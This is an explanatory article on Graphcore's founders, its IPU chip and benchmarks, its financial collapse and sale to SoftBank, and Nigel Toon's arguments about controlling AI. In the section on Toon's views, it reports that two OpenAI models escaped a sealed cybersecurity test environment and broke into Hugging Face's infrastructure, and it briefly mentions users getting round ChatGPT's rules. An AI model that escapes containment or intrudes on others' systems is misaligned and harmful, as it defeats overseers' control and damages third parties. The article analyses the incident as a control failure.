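# Graphcore's founders and leadership: Nigel Toon, Simon Knowles, the IPU and the sale to SoftBank

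## The founders and the processor they designed

Graphcore is a semiconductor company in Bristol, England, that designs processors for artificial intelligence. Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded it in 2016 to build a new kind of chip, the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), and compete with the graphics chips of Nvidia, the American company that supplies most AI hardware. Investors valued Graphcore at about $2.8 billion in 2020, but it sold few chips. The Japanese group SoftBank bought it in July 2024, and both founders have since left. Toon has written a book about AI, *How AI Thinks*, and argues in public about how people should control the technology and how much computing capacity Britain needs.

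### Toon and Knowles before Graphcore

Both men had spent their careers in chips, Toon mostly on the business side. According to *Nigel Toon*, a profile by the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab, he worked for 13 years at the American chip company Altera and built its European unit to more than $400 million in annual revenue. He then co-founded Icera, which made modem chips for 3G phones, and ran its sales and marketing. After that he was chief executive of two more venture-backed chip companies, Picochip and XMOS.

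Knowles is the engineer of the pair. He studied electrical engineering at Cambridge and has designed processors for over 30 years, according to Graphcore's biography, *Simon Knowles*. He co-founded Element 14, which Broadcom bought in 2000, and then Icera. Nvidia bought Icera in 2011 for $435 million, so the two founders had already sold a company to Nvidia before Graphcore began competing with it.

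The idea for Graphcore came a few months later. Toon (2026), in *Graphcore Co-Founder and Executive Chair, Nigel Toon, steps down*, dates it to a lunch with Knowles at the Marlborough Tavern, a pub in Bath, in January 2012. The two then spent about two years travelling to meet early AI researchers, many of whom later invested their own money. From 2014 they assembled a team, and XMOS housed the project for two years until Graphcore became a separate company in July 2016. Toon became chief executive, and Knowles, the chip's original architect, became chief technology officer.

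Toon and Knowles announced Graphcore publicly in October 2016. Feldman (2016), in *UK Startup Takes On GPUs with Neural Network Accelerator*, reported that the first product would arrive in the second half of 2017, but it didn't reach its first customer, Microsoft, until 2018.

### How the IPU works

A neural network is, in practice, a very large collection of numbers called weights or parameters. Training repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Inference uses the trained weights to produce an output from new input. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Most of those multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip with many small cores can do thousands of them at once.

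The graphics processing unit, or GPU, was already such a chip before anyone wanted one for AI. *Dissecting the Graphcore IPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (Jia, Tillman and colleagues, 2019), a study from the investment firm Citadel, describes how it manages so many cores. The cores work in groups, and every core in a group carries out the same instruction at the same moment on different data. Most of the data sits in separate memory chips beside the processor, which hold a lot but take a long time to reach. When one group is waiting for data, the hardware switches to another group whose data is ready. This works very well when neighbouring cores use neighbouring data and follow the same path through the program, but the GPU loses a good part of its speed when they don't.

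Knowles's design has no shared memory. It is built from tiles, each with one core and its own small block of memory. The first chip had 1,216 tiles, each with 256 KiB (roughly 260,000 bytes) of memory. Each tile can run a program unrelated to its neighbours' programs without losing speed, and it gets data from its own memory in six clock cycles, however scattered the requests. But Graphcore's *IPU hardware overview* explains that a tile can read only its own memory, which must also hold its program code.

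So data has to move between tiles, and it does so over an on-chip network called the exchange, which connects every tile to every other. Links between chips extend the network to tiles on other IPUs. Jia and colleagues measured 7.7 terabytes per second (TB/s) across the exchange when all tiles on one chip sent data to random destinations at once.

Suppose one layer of a network multiplies its input by a large matrix. Graphcore's software cuts the matrix into pieces and puts a piece on each tile. In the compute phase, each tile does the multiplication for its own piece, using only data in its own memory. Tiles that finish early wait for the rest. Once all the tiles have synchronised, they send their results to the tiles that need them for the next layer, which is called the exchange phase, and then start computing again.

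This scheme, called bulk synchronous parallel execution, dates from the 1980s. It prevents bugs in which one core overwrites a number while another is still using it. But each step lasts as long as its slowest tile takes, so faster tiles sit idle. Cutress (2021), in *Hot Chips 2021 Live Blog*, reported the split that Knowles showed at the Hot Chips engineering conference that August: 60% of cycles on computing, 30% on exchange and 10% on synchronising, though it varies with the algorithm.

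The design also strains power supplies, because more than a thousand tiles start work at the same instant. Knowles said Graphcore had learned from its first chip how hard this is to handle, particularly on a plug-in card. eeNews Europe's *GraphCore details power figures for Mk2 chip and AI system* quotes him giving this as the reason for housing the next chip in a separate box.

Poplar, Graphcore's programming software, places data across the processor's 1,216 separate memories so that programmers don't have to do it by hand. A researcher writes a model in a common framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, and Poplar turns it into a graph of data and operations. It spreads each array of numbers over many tiles and splits each operation into small pieces of code, which Graphcore's *Programming model* calls vertices. Each vertex belongs to one tile, and all the vertices that run in the same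 compute phase form a "compute set". The compiler works out the transfers between tiles before the program runs.

Jia and colleagues liked that a program could spread over several IPUs with no extra work, whereas programs in CUDA, Nvidia's equivalent software, needed extra effort to use more than one GPU. But straightforward code reached about a quarter of the theoretical speed of a tile's local memory, and only hand-written assembly language came close to all of it.

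### Why Knowles put the memory on the chip

Knowles explained his reasoning most fully in his workshop slides, Graphcore's *Scalable Silicon Compute* (2017). He noted that the best AI models were changing every year and growing more varied. Until people understood intelligence better, he thought, they needed machines that did not assume any one model structure.

Knowles also argued that memory could occupy silicon that power limits kept the chip from using for arithmetic. By his rough figures for the chips of the day, an arithmetic operation used 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and fetching its data from memory right beside the core added about 0.2, for a total of 1 picojoule. The largest chip a factory can make, if covered with arithmetic units, would perform 500 trillion operations per second and draw 500 watts, which Knowles ruled out as too much power. Halving the arithmetic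 would reduce the power to 250 watts and free a large part of the chip's surface. He used that space for memory, which he estimated at 225 MB.

He also compared two ways of using 240 watts. A GPU with 16 GB of memory beside it receives data from that memory at 900 GB/s, while a pair of IPUs with about 600 MB of memory on the chips can access it at 90 TB/s. The IPUs' memory is a hundred times as fast but has about a twenty-seventh of the capacity, and much of Graphcore's later technical history follows from that tradeoff.

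Knowles knew the chip's memory capacity was small and had ways to use less of it. One was to feed each chip only a few training examples at a time. Another was to discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed. He said this second method cut memory use by about four-fifths for one image network, DenseNet-201, but required about 25% more arithmetic.

By Hot Chips 2021, Knowles was also making an argument about cost. GPUs for AI use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips packed tightly against the processor. According to Cutress, Knowles said that 40 GB of it triples the cost of a processor. He preferred a lot of fast memory on the chip and cheap, slow, ordinary memory further away. He still cared about energy, and eeNews Europe quoted him telling the audience that with memory spread among the cores, "the energy of arithmetic dominates, which is what we want".

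### Three chips, and what fits on them

Graphcore sold three versions of the IPU. It named the first two Colossus, after the wartime code-breaking computer at Bletchley Park.

| Chip | Year | Tiles | Transistors | On-chip memory | Nominal memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Colossus | 2018 | 1,216 | 23.6 billion | 304 MiB | 45 TB/s |
| Second Colossus | 2020 | 1,472 | 59.4 billion | 897 MiB | 47 TB/s |
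| Bow | 2022 | 1,472 | 59 billion | 897 MiB | 65 TB/s |

The biggest change came with the second chip, which Toon (2020), in *Introducing 2nd Generation IPU Systems for AI at Scale*, presented as having three times the memory of the first. Bow changed much less. Toon and Knowles (2022), in *The WoW Factor*, describe a processor with the same tiles and memory as its predecessor, bonded to a second layer of silicon full of capacitors. These steady the power supply, so the chip could run up to 40% faster.

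Trade articles are unreliable on the IPU's memory. Peddie, in *Graphcore’s IPU doing well at SoftBank*, gives Bow 47.5 MB and attributes denser memory to the second layer. eeNews Europe gives the second Colossus 896 megabits, which is too low by a factor of eight. Graphcore's own figures are consistent, since 624 KiB on each of 1,472 tiles comes to 897 MiB, which the company usually rounds to 900 MB.

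In 2019, 900 MB looked like ample memory. Jia and colleagues thought even the first chip's 304 MiB would typically hold many of the models then in use. ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying images, has about 25 million parameters, which take up 50 MB at two bytes each.

A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by later standards, has 14 GB of weights at two bytes each. At roughly 0.9 GB per chip, holding them takes about 16 IPUs. A single Nvidia A100, the GPU that Graphcore was competing with in 2020, could hold them all in the 40 or 80 GB of memory beside it. GPT-3, which OpenAI published two months before the second Colossus came out, has 175 billion parameters. Its weights would need nearly 400 IPUs, or five of the larger A100s. Besides the weights, tiles need room for code and intermediate results, and training takes several times as much memory.

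Graphcore's answer was external memory. Toon announced up to 450 GB of it for each machine of four second-generation chips, enough on paper to hold GPT-3's weights. But tiles cannot read this memory directly, so they have to stop computing, synchronise, and copy data in during an exchange phase. The data also has to pass through a separate gateway chip, a limitation that XPU.pub's *SoftBank Acquires Beleaguered Graphcore* singles out. Toon's post advertised 180 TB/s for the combined memory system, but the on-chip memory of the four chips already accounts for roughly that figure, so it can't be the bandwidth of the external memory.

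Graphcore's slides for Bow list two 16 GB/s connections per chip for PCIe, the type of link that leads to the gateway. If the weights come that way, a four-chip machine needs at least a tenth of a second to read 14 GB. An A100 reads its own memory at 2 TB/s, according to teaching slides from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2024), so it can read the same weights in 7 milliseconds.

Whether this matters depends on the job. In training, the chip uses each weight for a whole batch of examples once it arrives, and Knowles argued at Hot Chips that ordinary memory was fast enough to stream the weights of large models. A chatbot writing for one user needs every weight again for each new word or part of a word, so the slow route would delay it badly. For very large models, Knowles also hoped to use sparse computation, in which the chip skips weights that are zero. *Designing the Colossus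 Mk2 IPU* (Doherty, 2021) reports that he thought it important for the multi-trillion-parameter models that human-level machine intelligence would require. The IPU's independent tiles ought to be good at sparse computation. But the language models that became dominant ran mostly on large dense matrices, which GPUs handle best, and XPU.pub judged the IPU poorly suited to these models as they kept growing.

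### The speed claims

Nvidia has long since replaced every GPU in the comparisons that follow, so the comparisons are of historical interest. They are also easy to misread because the unit of comparison keeps changing.

In 2016, before there was a chip to test, Toon told Feldman that the IPU would be 5 to 10 times faster than Nvidia's Pascal GPUs at deep learning. He said it would be 50 to 100 times faster on programs poorly suited to GPUs.

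The Citadel study of December 2019 is the most careful early measurement of the IPU's performance. Graphcore supplied the test machine and checked the manuscript for mistakes, but did not fund the work. Jia and colleagues compared a single first-generation Colossus chip with a single Nvidia V100, using each maker's own software to multiply large square matrices. In single precision (32-bit numbers), the IPU was faster, at 18.9 trillion operations per second against the V100's 15.5 trillion. In mixed precision, where the chips multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, the IPU was slower, at 58.9 trillion against 90.0 trillion, although both chips had a theoretical peak of about 125 trillion. The V100 could also multiply much larger matrices in single precision, with about 50,000 rows and columns against the IPU's 2,944.

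The study's results for convolutions, the main operation in image networks, were mixed. On the layers of ResNet-50, the IPU ran at 0.6 to 6 times the speed of the V100. On one layer of ResNeXt, a network that splits its work into many small groups, it was 705 times faster. The V100 managed only 0.04 trillion operations per second on that layer, a tiny fraction of what it could do, so the gap mostly reflects how badly the GPU and its software handled that kind of layer. The result still supports the narrower claim that independent tiles suit fragmented work.

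Kahn (2020), in *Startup Graphcore takes on Nvidia with latest A.I. chip*, reported Graphcore's claim that its second Colossus chips, sold in sets of four, ran up to 16 times faster than Nvidia's. Toon also gave Kahn a cost comparison from Graphcore's own image classification tests, with eight of its four-chip machines at $259,000 and sixteen of Nvidia's eight-GPU DGX systems at about $3 million.

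Benchmarks that Graphcore published late that year help explain numbers of this size. They compared a four-IPU machine with one A100, on the grounds that the two were closest in price and power. The machine was 2.6 times as fast at training ResNet-50, so each IPU did about 0.65 of the work of an A100. On EfficientNet, another network made of small grouped operations, the machine was 10 times as fast, or 18 times with an optimised version of the model, so each IPU did 2.5 to 4.5 times the work of an A100.

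In June 2021 Graphcore entered MLPerf, the industry's shared benchmark, in which companies train the same models to the same accuracy and publish their times. Its "closed" division fixes the model and the training method, while the "open" division lets entrants adapt them. Graphcore entered a system of 16 IPUs and compared it with a DGX holding eight A100s. ServeTheHome's *Graphcore Celebrates a Stunning Loss at MLPerf Training v1.0* (2021) reports that the IPU system was slower on both tests, despite having twice as many chips. ResNet-50 took 37.12 minutes to train on the IPUs and 28.77 on the GPUs. BERT, a language model, took 34.49 minutes on the IPUs and 21.69 on the GPUs, and the IPUs still needed 27.75 minutes in the open division.

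Graphcore still claimed a win on price. Its *Raising the bar* puts its system at a list price of $149,995 and the DGX at around $300,000, which gives the IPUs 1.6 times the performance per dollar on ResNet-50 and 1.3 times on BERT. The arithmetic is correct but depends heavily on the $300,000 figure, and ServeTheHome objected that this was the wrong comparison. At these training times, Graphcore's advantage disappears if a buyer can get eight A100s for less than about $194,000 (ResNet-50) or $239,000 (BERT). SemiAnalysis' *Graphcore Looks Like A Complete Failure In Machine Learning Training Performance* compared the IPUs with a Supermicro machine instead of Nvidia's premium system and found that both wins became losses. It also pointed out that the two kinds of chip are almost exactly the same size, so Graphcore was using twice the silicon.

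Better software closed part of the gap. *Performance at Scale* (Fyles and Iyer, 2021) reported that by that December the 16 IPUs trained ResNet-50 in 28.3 minutes, against 29.1 for the DGX, with no change to the hardware. In the June 2022 round, Graphcore announced that 16 Bow chips had beaten the eight A100s by 31% on the same network. By then the A100 was two years old and Nvidia had announced its successor.

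## Competing with Nvidia and the sale to SoftBank

Graphcore's sales collapsed in 2022, the year its Bow chips beat Nvidia's A100 at training ResNet-50. The company had about 500 employees and revenue of $2.7 million that year, roughly the price of eighteen of its 16-chip systems at the 2021 list price.

To compete with Nvidia, Graphcore had to give customers a good chip, software that ran their existing models, engineers who could help when something broke, and some confidence that the company would survive to make its next chip. It had to pay for all of this long before the sales came in.

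### Raising $700 million and selling very little

Investors were willing to fund Graphcore at first. They put in $30 million in 2016, and by November 2017 they valued the company at more than $1 billion. In December 2020 they added $222 million at a $2.8 billion valuation. Toon puts the total raised at over $600 million, Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024) gives nearly $700 million, and Turing Post found a figure of over $710 million on one of Graphcore's web pages.

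According to UKTN's *Bristol chip firm Graphcore seeks new investment as losses widen* (2023), revenue was $5 million in 2021, the first full year after that last round, and fell 46% in 2022. The pre-tax loss rose 11% that year to $204.6 million. Over the two years, Graphcore lost almost $390 million on revenue of less than $8 million, so the $222 million would have covered little more than a year of losses.

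Graphcore blamed the wider economy and weaker hardware sales to important customers. It cut its staff by 21% to 494 and closed its operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea, according to DCD's *Graphcore's losses grow, AI chip company seeks new funding to survive*. In accounts published in autumn 2023, the company warned of "material uncertainty" about its survival unless it raised new money by May 2024.

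By then Graphcore's investors had cut their valuations of the company. Molten Ventures, a listed British fund that had invested a total of £24 million in Graphcore, valued its stake at £113.5 million in 2022, £37.2 million in 2023 and £20.6 million in March 2024, according to Sifted's *Graphcore investor cuts stake valuation by 45%* (2024). Sequoia, a large American venture capital firm, had written its stake down to zero.

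Revenue recovered to only about $4 million in 2023. In 2019 Toon had predicted $1 billion for 2024, according to Sifted's *Graphcore cofounder exits company one year on from SoftBank acquisition* (2025).

### Why so few customers switched

The usual explanation for Graphcore's difficulty competing with Nvidia is CUDA, the Nvidia software to which most AI developers had tied years of code and experience. Graphcore's own software, Poplar, could take a model written in PyTorch, but a team that had written its own GPU code had to rewrite it and learn how to make it fast on an unfamiliar chip. Turing Post quotes an unnamed AI researcher who worked extensively with Graphcore and thought the IPU was better than Nvidia's chips in certain cases, but still found it much easier to develop software for Nvidia's chips and considered competing with Nvidia "nearly impossible".

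Peddie writes that research labs and drug companies used IPUs productively, but that large cloud companies and other businesses stayed with GPUs because the cost of switching was prohibitive, however good the IPU was.

That claim is too strong, because other chips have since overcome the same obstacle. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists several that have won real deployment, including Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and the wafer-sized processor of the American company Cerebras. Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million Trainium chips. In November 2026, International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal* reported that Cerebras had signed a cloud deal with Microsoft and held $26.1 billion in future revenue commitments.

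Google and Amazon could install their chips in their own data centres, while Graphcore had to persuade outside customers to buy its chips. Cerebras also needed outside customers, but it runs inference for OpenAI, and inference is easier to move to a new chip than research is. The supplier has to get a finished model working well, and the model's users may never know which chip it runs on. Graphcore wanted to sell to researchers who were trying out new kinds of model, and they change their code all the time.

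Customers are also more willing to switch when the new product is much better. The IPU was sometimes much better on unusual neural networks, but on standard ones it offered a modest saving at best, and few customers would rewrite their software for that.

A big cloud customer could have changed this, and Graphcore seemed for a while to have one in Microsoft, which agreed in 2019 to take IPUs for its cloud service. Developers could have tried them there without buying hardware. Sifted valued the deal at $1 billion. In October 2022, UKTN's *Graphcore loses Microsoft deal as key investors write down stake value* (2022), citing The Times, reported that the deal had fallen through.

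The loss of Microsoft explains much of the gap between Toon's forecast and Graphcore's actual revenue, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft didn't want more IPUs. Graphcore's revenue from all customers in 2021 was only $5 million, so Microsoft can't have been buying many even before the deal ended.

A dispute with HyperAI, a small cloud company in Amsterdam, gives an idea of what dealing with Graphcore was like during the job cuts, though mostly from HyperAI's side. In DCD's *HyperAI CEO accuses Graphcore of absurd behavior during tumultuous two year period*, chief executive Andrew Foe says he ordered a 16-chip Bow system in April 2022, but Graphcore didn't ship it until August and had configured it wrongly, so HyperAI couldn't launch its service until December.

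The next month, by Foe's account, a Graphcore manager asked why HyperAI was calling itself a cloud partner when another company, G-Core, had exclusive rights in Europe. Foe says nobody had told him about the exclusive rights. Toon tried to smooth things over, but then told Foe that Graphcore probably couldn't provide the technical support it had offered, because it had let so many engineers go. Foe also alleges that Graphcore later denied selling him the system and claimed that he had bought components from a distributor.

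HyperAI sued Graphcore for breach of contract in March 2024 and has become an Nvidia partner, according to Techzine's *After Arm adventure, SoftBank acquires British AI firm Graphcore*. Graphcore told DCD that it would "vigorously dispute HyperAI's meritless claims".

Even if Foe is right about everything, the quarrel came too late to have caused the collapse in sales. But the job cuts would have hurt sales further. Graphcore cut engineers because it was selling too little, and with fewer engineers it had less to offer customers thinking of leaving Nvidia.

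US export rules explain less of Graphcore's difficulties. Bloomberg's *Graphcore lays off most of its staff in China* (2023) reported that the rules had led Graphcore to stop selling in China, which made up 20% to 25% of its business. If that share refers to revenue, it comes to at most about $1 million of the 2023 total. Graphcore lost a large market where it might have grown, but its sales elsewhere were already tiny.

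When Toon announced the sale, he told reporters that Graphcore's "missing ingredient" had been "scale and level of investment". The company had grown to 500 people, he said, while its competitors had tens of thousands working on the same problem. He also told the BBC that Graphcore had gone "toe to toe" with the largest companies despite having far less money.

Former employees told Sifted that Graphcore had made poor decisions about its technology and commercial strategy, and that the AI market had moved in a direction that did not suit it.

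These accounts are compatible. A company of 500 people can't match Nvidia on every kind of model, so it has to bet on what its customers will want. Knowles's bet on variety went wrong when the market settled on large language models. More money would have given Graphcore time to recover and build a different chip, but it probably wouldn't have helped the company sell many more of the chips it already had.

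Toon has a point about how much money the business takes. Harold (2026) reports in *Europe's AI chip moment* that Fractile, a newer British company that designs inference chips, raised $720 million in a single round in November 2026. That is about as much as Graphcore raised in total as an independent company, and Fractile doesn't plan to deliver its first commercial chips until 2027.

### The sale and who got paid

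Graphcore had been exploring a sale for more than £400 million ($504 million) since February 2024, according to DCD's *SoftBank acquires British AI chip designer Graphcore*. Toon says its "close partnership" with SoftBank, the eventual buyer, began in 2023. SoftBank had owned the British chip designer Arm since 2016.

SoftBank took control of Graphcore on 11 July 2024. Five directors left that day, including a Sequoia partner, and three SoftBank appointees joined, according to Companies House's *Graphcore Limited* entry in Britain's official company register. Toon and Knowles kept their jobs.

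Neither side disclosed the price. BBC's *Pioneering British AI chip designer bought by Japanese firm* mentions a reported $500 million, which Toon told journalists was inaccurate. The Financial Times put the price just above $600 million, according to Turing Post, and Bloomberg's sources said only that it was below $700 million. All of these figures are far below the 2020 valuation. Sifted's sources said the price was less than investors had put in, which mattered a great deal to the staff.

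Venture capital investors usually buy preference shares. When someone buys the company, these investors get their money back first, and holders of ordinary shares divide what remains. Employees typically have ordinary shares, or options to buy them.

Suppose, using round numbers rather than Graphcore's actual terms, that investors' preference shares entitle them to $700 million and the buyer pays $600 million. The investors take all of it, about 86 cents for every dollar they are owed, and the ordinary shareholders get nothing. An employee with 0.1% of the company might have valued that stake at $2.8 million based on the 2020 valuation, but it is now worth nothing. If the buyer had paid $800 million, the ordinary shareholders would have had $100 million to divide.

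Toon confirmed to Sifted that employees would receive nothing for their ordinary shares, whether held as options or stock awards. He said that he would receive a payout himself, but Sifted doesn't report the amount or what it was for. A founder can receive money when ordinary shares are worth nothing because he also owns preference shares, or because the buyer pays managers separately to stay.

Toon answered the criticism by saying that current employees had done better than former ones, some of whom would get nothing, according to Computing's *SoftBank acquires British AI chipmaker Graphcore*. He added that there were several ways to structure an acquisition. He probably meant that SoftBank had offered money outside the share sale to people it wanted to keep. That makes commercial sense for a buyer paying mostly for a team of engineers, but it did nothing for people who had accepted shares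 as part of their pay and then left or lost their jobs in the cuts.

Morningstar's *Bristol-based AI chipmaker Graphcore bought by SoftBank* reports that the sale valued the Graphcore holding of one fund, Schroder British Opportunities, at 22% more than its last valuation. Schroders had already marked the investment down, so the fund did not necessarily make a profit.

### Graphcore under SoftBank

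Graphcore's first accounts after the sale, for the 15 months to March 2025, show a turnover of £70.8 million, up from about £3.1 million in 2023. Endole's *Graphcore Limited*, a summary of the company's filings, gives these figures but doesn't identify who paid. Graphcore announced little in those months apart from a plan to hire 75 people, so the money probably came from SoftBank for development work rather than from outside customers. The company was still shrinking, with 342 employees compared with 433 in the previous accounts, and its cash had fallen by half to £27.7 million.

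Knowles left the board on 20 August 2025. Graphcore told Sifted that he had decided to leave "to enjoy his many other interests in life". Sifted wrote that the company had removed him as a director, but Endole lists a resignation. Companies report both on the same official form.

Toon had hinted in an interview with The Times that he might step back too, but Graphcore said that August that he was staying and still led the company. Sometime in the next eleven months he moved from chief executive to executive chair, and he left that post on 31 July 2026.

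His farewell post describes Marcus McElroy as "at the helm" but doesn't give McElroy's title or the date he took over. McElroy became a director of Graphcore on 18 December 2025. He came from Arm, another part of SoftBank's chip business. The Org's *Marcus McElroy* lists him as a vice president of engineering there who led teams designing complete chips and the components that connect their parts.

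Graphcore has much more money under McElroy than it had under Toon and Knowles. On 10 April 2026 it issued a single share for $457 million. Digital Today, citing CNBC, says a Graphcore spokesperson confirmed that the money came from SoftBank, and that a person familiar with both companies expected more funding during the year.

Issuing a single share is a simple way for a parent company to put in cash. SoftBank already owned all of Graphcore, so the number of new shares made no difference to its ownership. The filings listed in CompTrack's *Graphcore Limited* show the company's nominal share capital rising from $130,005 to $130,006, and SoftBank had used the same method for smaller sums since July 2025. The share brought in about two-thirds as much as Graphcore had raised from all its investors before the sale.

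Much of the new spending has gone on staff. In his farewell post, Toon wrote that Graphcore was approaching 1,000 employees, nearly three times the number reported in its accounts to March 2025. It had opened development centres in Austin, Texas, and Bengaluru, India, and was about to move into a new headquarters in Bristol. Peddie describes the Indian site as a £1 billion commitment that would create 500 semiconductor jobs.

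SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, wants the group to become the leading platform for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. At the June 2025 shareholder meeting, he mentioned Graphcore alongside Arm, SoftBank's investment in OpenAI, and Ampere, a designer of server processors that SoftBank was then planning to buy (China Daily, 2025). SoftBank now reports Arm, Ampere and Graphcore together as a segment called AI Computing. The segment's loss widened in 2026 as all three spent more on research and development, according to Webull, which cites CNBC.

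SoftBank has been much vaguer about what Graphcore is building. SoftBank Group's Japanese-language annual report, *ソフトバンクグループレポート 2026* (2026), describes Graphcore's business as designing and developing chips specialised for AI, and names no product. Graphcore told Sifted in 2025 only that it was developing "the next generation of AI compute".

Peddie writes that Graphcore and Ampere are jointly developing a chip called Izanagi, which combines the IPU's design with Ampere's processors. He says SoftBank intends to install it in 2026 in the data centres of Stargate, its joint project with OpenAI. SoftBank's description of Graphcore doesn't support this account, so it remains unconfirmed.

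Peddie's broader argument, which doesn't depend on that chip, is that SoftBank owns the chip designers and has a large stake in the data centres, so it could give Graphcore a guaranteed customer, as Google did for its TPU. Graphcore never had one as an independent company. It would still have to make a chip good enough that SoftBank's partners, who can buy from Nvidia, are willing to run their models on it.

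## Controlling AI: Toon's book and public views

SoftBank's founder wants to build superintelligence, but Toon has been less enthusiastic about such goals. In November 2024, four months after the sale, he discussed on the Growth Talks podcast episode *Nigel Toon on How AI Thinks* (2024) why he thought pursuing artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work, might be misguided. Toon prefers to describe AI as a tool that makes people smarter, and he has argued in a book and several articles that people can keep it under control.

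### The book and its readers

*How AI Thinks* (Toon, 2024) is for curious people with no background in maths or science. Toon says friends, doctors, civil servants, the prime minister and members of the royal family have asked him about AI, and many people have told him that it scares them. He thinks they are afraid because they don't understand it, so he spends much of the book explaining it. The book starts with the history of computing, then compares AI with human intelligence, and ends with AI's uses, risks and controls.

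Toon explains learning with the example of a child who learns to recognise cats. A photograph is only a set of dots until somebody tells the child "this is a cat", which gives the data context and turns it into information. After a few more cats the child can generalise, which Toon calls knowledge, and pointing out new cats shows intelligence. In ordinary programming people write out every step of a task, whereas in machine learning they supply a method that the computer uses to build a model from examples.

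The press mostly liked the book. Hunt (2024) called it timely and accessible in *A fascinating tale of how AI grew and the surprise role of misogyny*, and the publisher's page quotes John Thornhill of the Financial Times calling it "brisk and well-grounded". In *How AI Thinks brings AI to the people*, Flaherty found it a sensible, easy read but thin in places, and said it left out some key research on bias and the work of Timnit Gebru and other ethics researchers who had lost their jobs at Google.

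Readers who knew the subject were often harsher. One Goodreads review lists errors from the first 38 pages. The reviewer says that Toon uses "parameters" to mean the features a network recognises, when parameters are the adjustable weights, and that he cites Gödel's incompleteness theorems to explain why a computer can't work through every possible game of chess or Go. The objection about Gödel is right, because his theorems concern statements that a formal system can't prove, however long anyone searches.

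These slips don't damage Toon's case about control, but a complaint from another Goodreads reviewer might. The reviewer says Toon trusts people's ability to regulate themselves far too much and is therefore naive about the risks of AI.

### Three meanings of control

A system is under technical control if it does what its operators intend, and under legal control if the law governs how people build and use it. Accountability means that some person or organisation has to answer for what the system does. A system can lack one of these and still have the others. For example, a driver whose brakes fail has lost technical control of the car, but traffic law still applies and the manufacturer may still have to answer for the brakes.

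Toon uses the one word for all three, and his case is much better for accountability than for technical control.

### Can a tool get out of hand?

Toon argues in the book's introduction that people have technical control over AI because they invented the method by which it learns, and its behaviour comes from that method and the information it learns from. He concludes that AI is a tool like any other machine, with limits on what it can do, and that it "is under our control".

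The last step is the problem, because choosing how a system learns doesn't settle what it learns. Nobody writes out the steps that a trained network will follow, which is how Toon himself distinguishes it from an ordinary program. His examples support this too. Meta's experimental chatbot told users that Mark Zuckerberg's company "exploits people for money". ChatGPT's users kept finding prompts that got round its rules, and Toon's car sometimes reads a 30 mph sign as 80.

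Toon could answer that these are faults in what is still a tool. He quotes Alan Turing's remark that a machine expected to be infallible can't also be intelligent. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks the chatbot had a grudge against Zuckerberg. But if control means that the system does what its operators intend, they lose control whenever a fault makes it do something else.

Toon believes that humans still run AI and that it is a long way from replicating consciousness or the complexity of the brain, according to an interviewer for Marshwood Vale Magazine. One Goodreads reader says his book argues that a runaway growth in machine intelligence is unlikely and that the danger is human misuse.

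Consciousness may not matter much here, though. A chess program pursues checkmate without feeling anything, and a far more capable system could pursue a badly chosen goal in the same way. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* summarises a broader argument for worry from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that people have deliberately set out to create something cleverer than themselves and seem likely to succeed, which creates risks up to and including extinction.

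Toon answers that AI will increase human intelligence as engines increased human strength. This comparison assumes that AI, like an engine, will have no part in deciding where to go, which Russell disputes. In the Blavatnik article, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute also replies that energy and water supplies limit this sort of risk. Scarce electricity could slow such systems down, but it wouldn't keep them under human control.

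### A test that went wrong

OpenAI has since disclosed an incident that bears directly on the claim that AI stays under its users' direction. According to the University of Sydney, two of OpenAI's models got out of their sealed test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, reached the open internet and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Hugging Face confirmed the intrusion.

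This is a failure of technical control. People had designed the training method and set up the test, which by Toon's argument should have been enough to keep the models under control. The case is much weaker evidence that the models had aims of their own, since they may have pursued the test's objective by a route that nobody had blocked. A single break-in during a cybersecurity test also does not show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use.

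Toon could fairly point out that people chose to run the test and built the environment that failed to contain the models. But those people had sealed the environment to prevent exactly that.

Elsewhere in his introduction, Toon writes more carefully that AI "can be kept firmly under human control". That may turn out to be true, but it depends on working safeguards, and the origin of the learning method does little to guarantee them.

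### Regulating people instead of machines

Toon is more convincing about who should answer for harm. He made his case in *AI Safety Summit* (Toon, 2023), nine days before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park, which he was due to attend. He argues that AI may seem to have human attributes, but its behaviour results from a method that people developed, so it is a mistake to blame the machine. He therefore wants regulation to control the developers of AI systems and the organisations that use them.

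Here Toon means legal control and accountability, and his argument still holds after the break-in at Hugging Face. Even when a model does something nobody intended, somebody trained it and somebody chose to run it. He also writes that regulation "cannot rely on the AI controlling itself", although he accepts that some methods can help.

Governments have argued over whether to regulate AI models or only particular uses of them. Toon's proposal covers both by focusing on the people involved. He wants developers to make systems secure by design and train them on robust, unbiased data, and he wants new tools for testing them.

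Holding both developers and users responsible doesn't settle how to divide the blame between them. OpenAI had both trained the models and run the test that went wrong, but often one company trains a model and another uses it, and each can blame the other. Toon's comparison with aviation, where independent bodies investigate accidents, is his most helpful idea on this problem. Investigators could establish what each party did, but a court would still need a rule to decide who pays.

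Toon proposes that AI developers adopt the medical principle "first do no harm" as a professional ethic. (He attributes the phrase to the Hippocratic Oath, which doesn't contain it.) Universities would teach the principle, global standards would require it, and awards would honour people who followed it. Experts would also report wrongdoing by their peers, as doctors do. He suggests starting with this because frontier AI researchers already form a close community, so they could adopt an ethical code much sooner than the world could agree on regulation.

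A University of Cambridge commentary on the summit draws a different lesson from medicine, arguing that society can't rely on voluntary self-regulation for such a powerful technology and that regulators need the power to intervene at each stage of development, as they do with new drugs. Doctors can also lose their licence, which is a stronger deterrent than missing out on an award. Toon calls ethics only a first step and wants the principle to be mandatory, but somebody would then have to enforce it.

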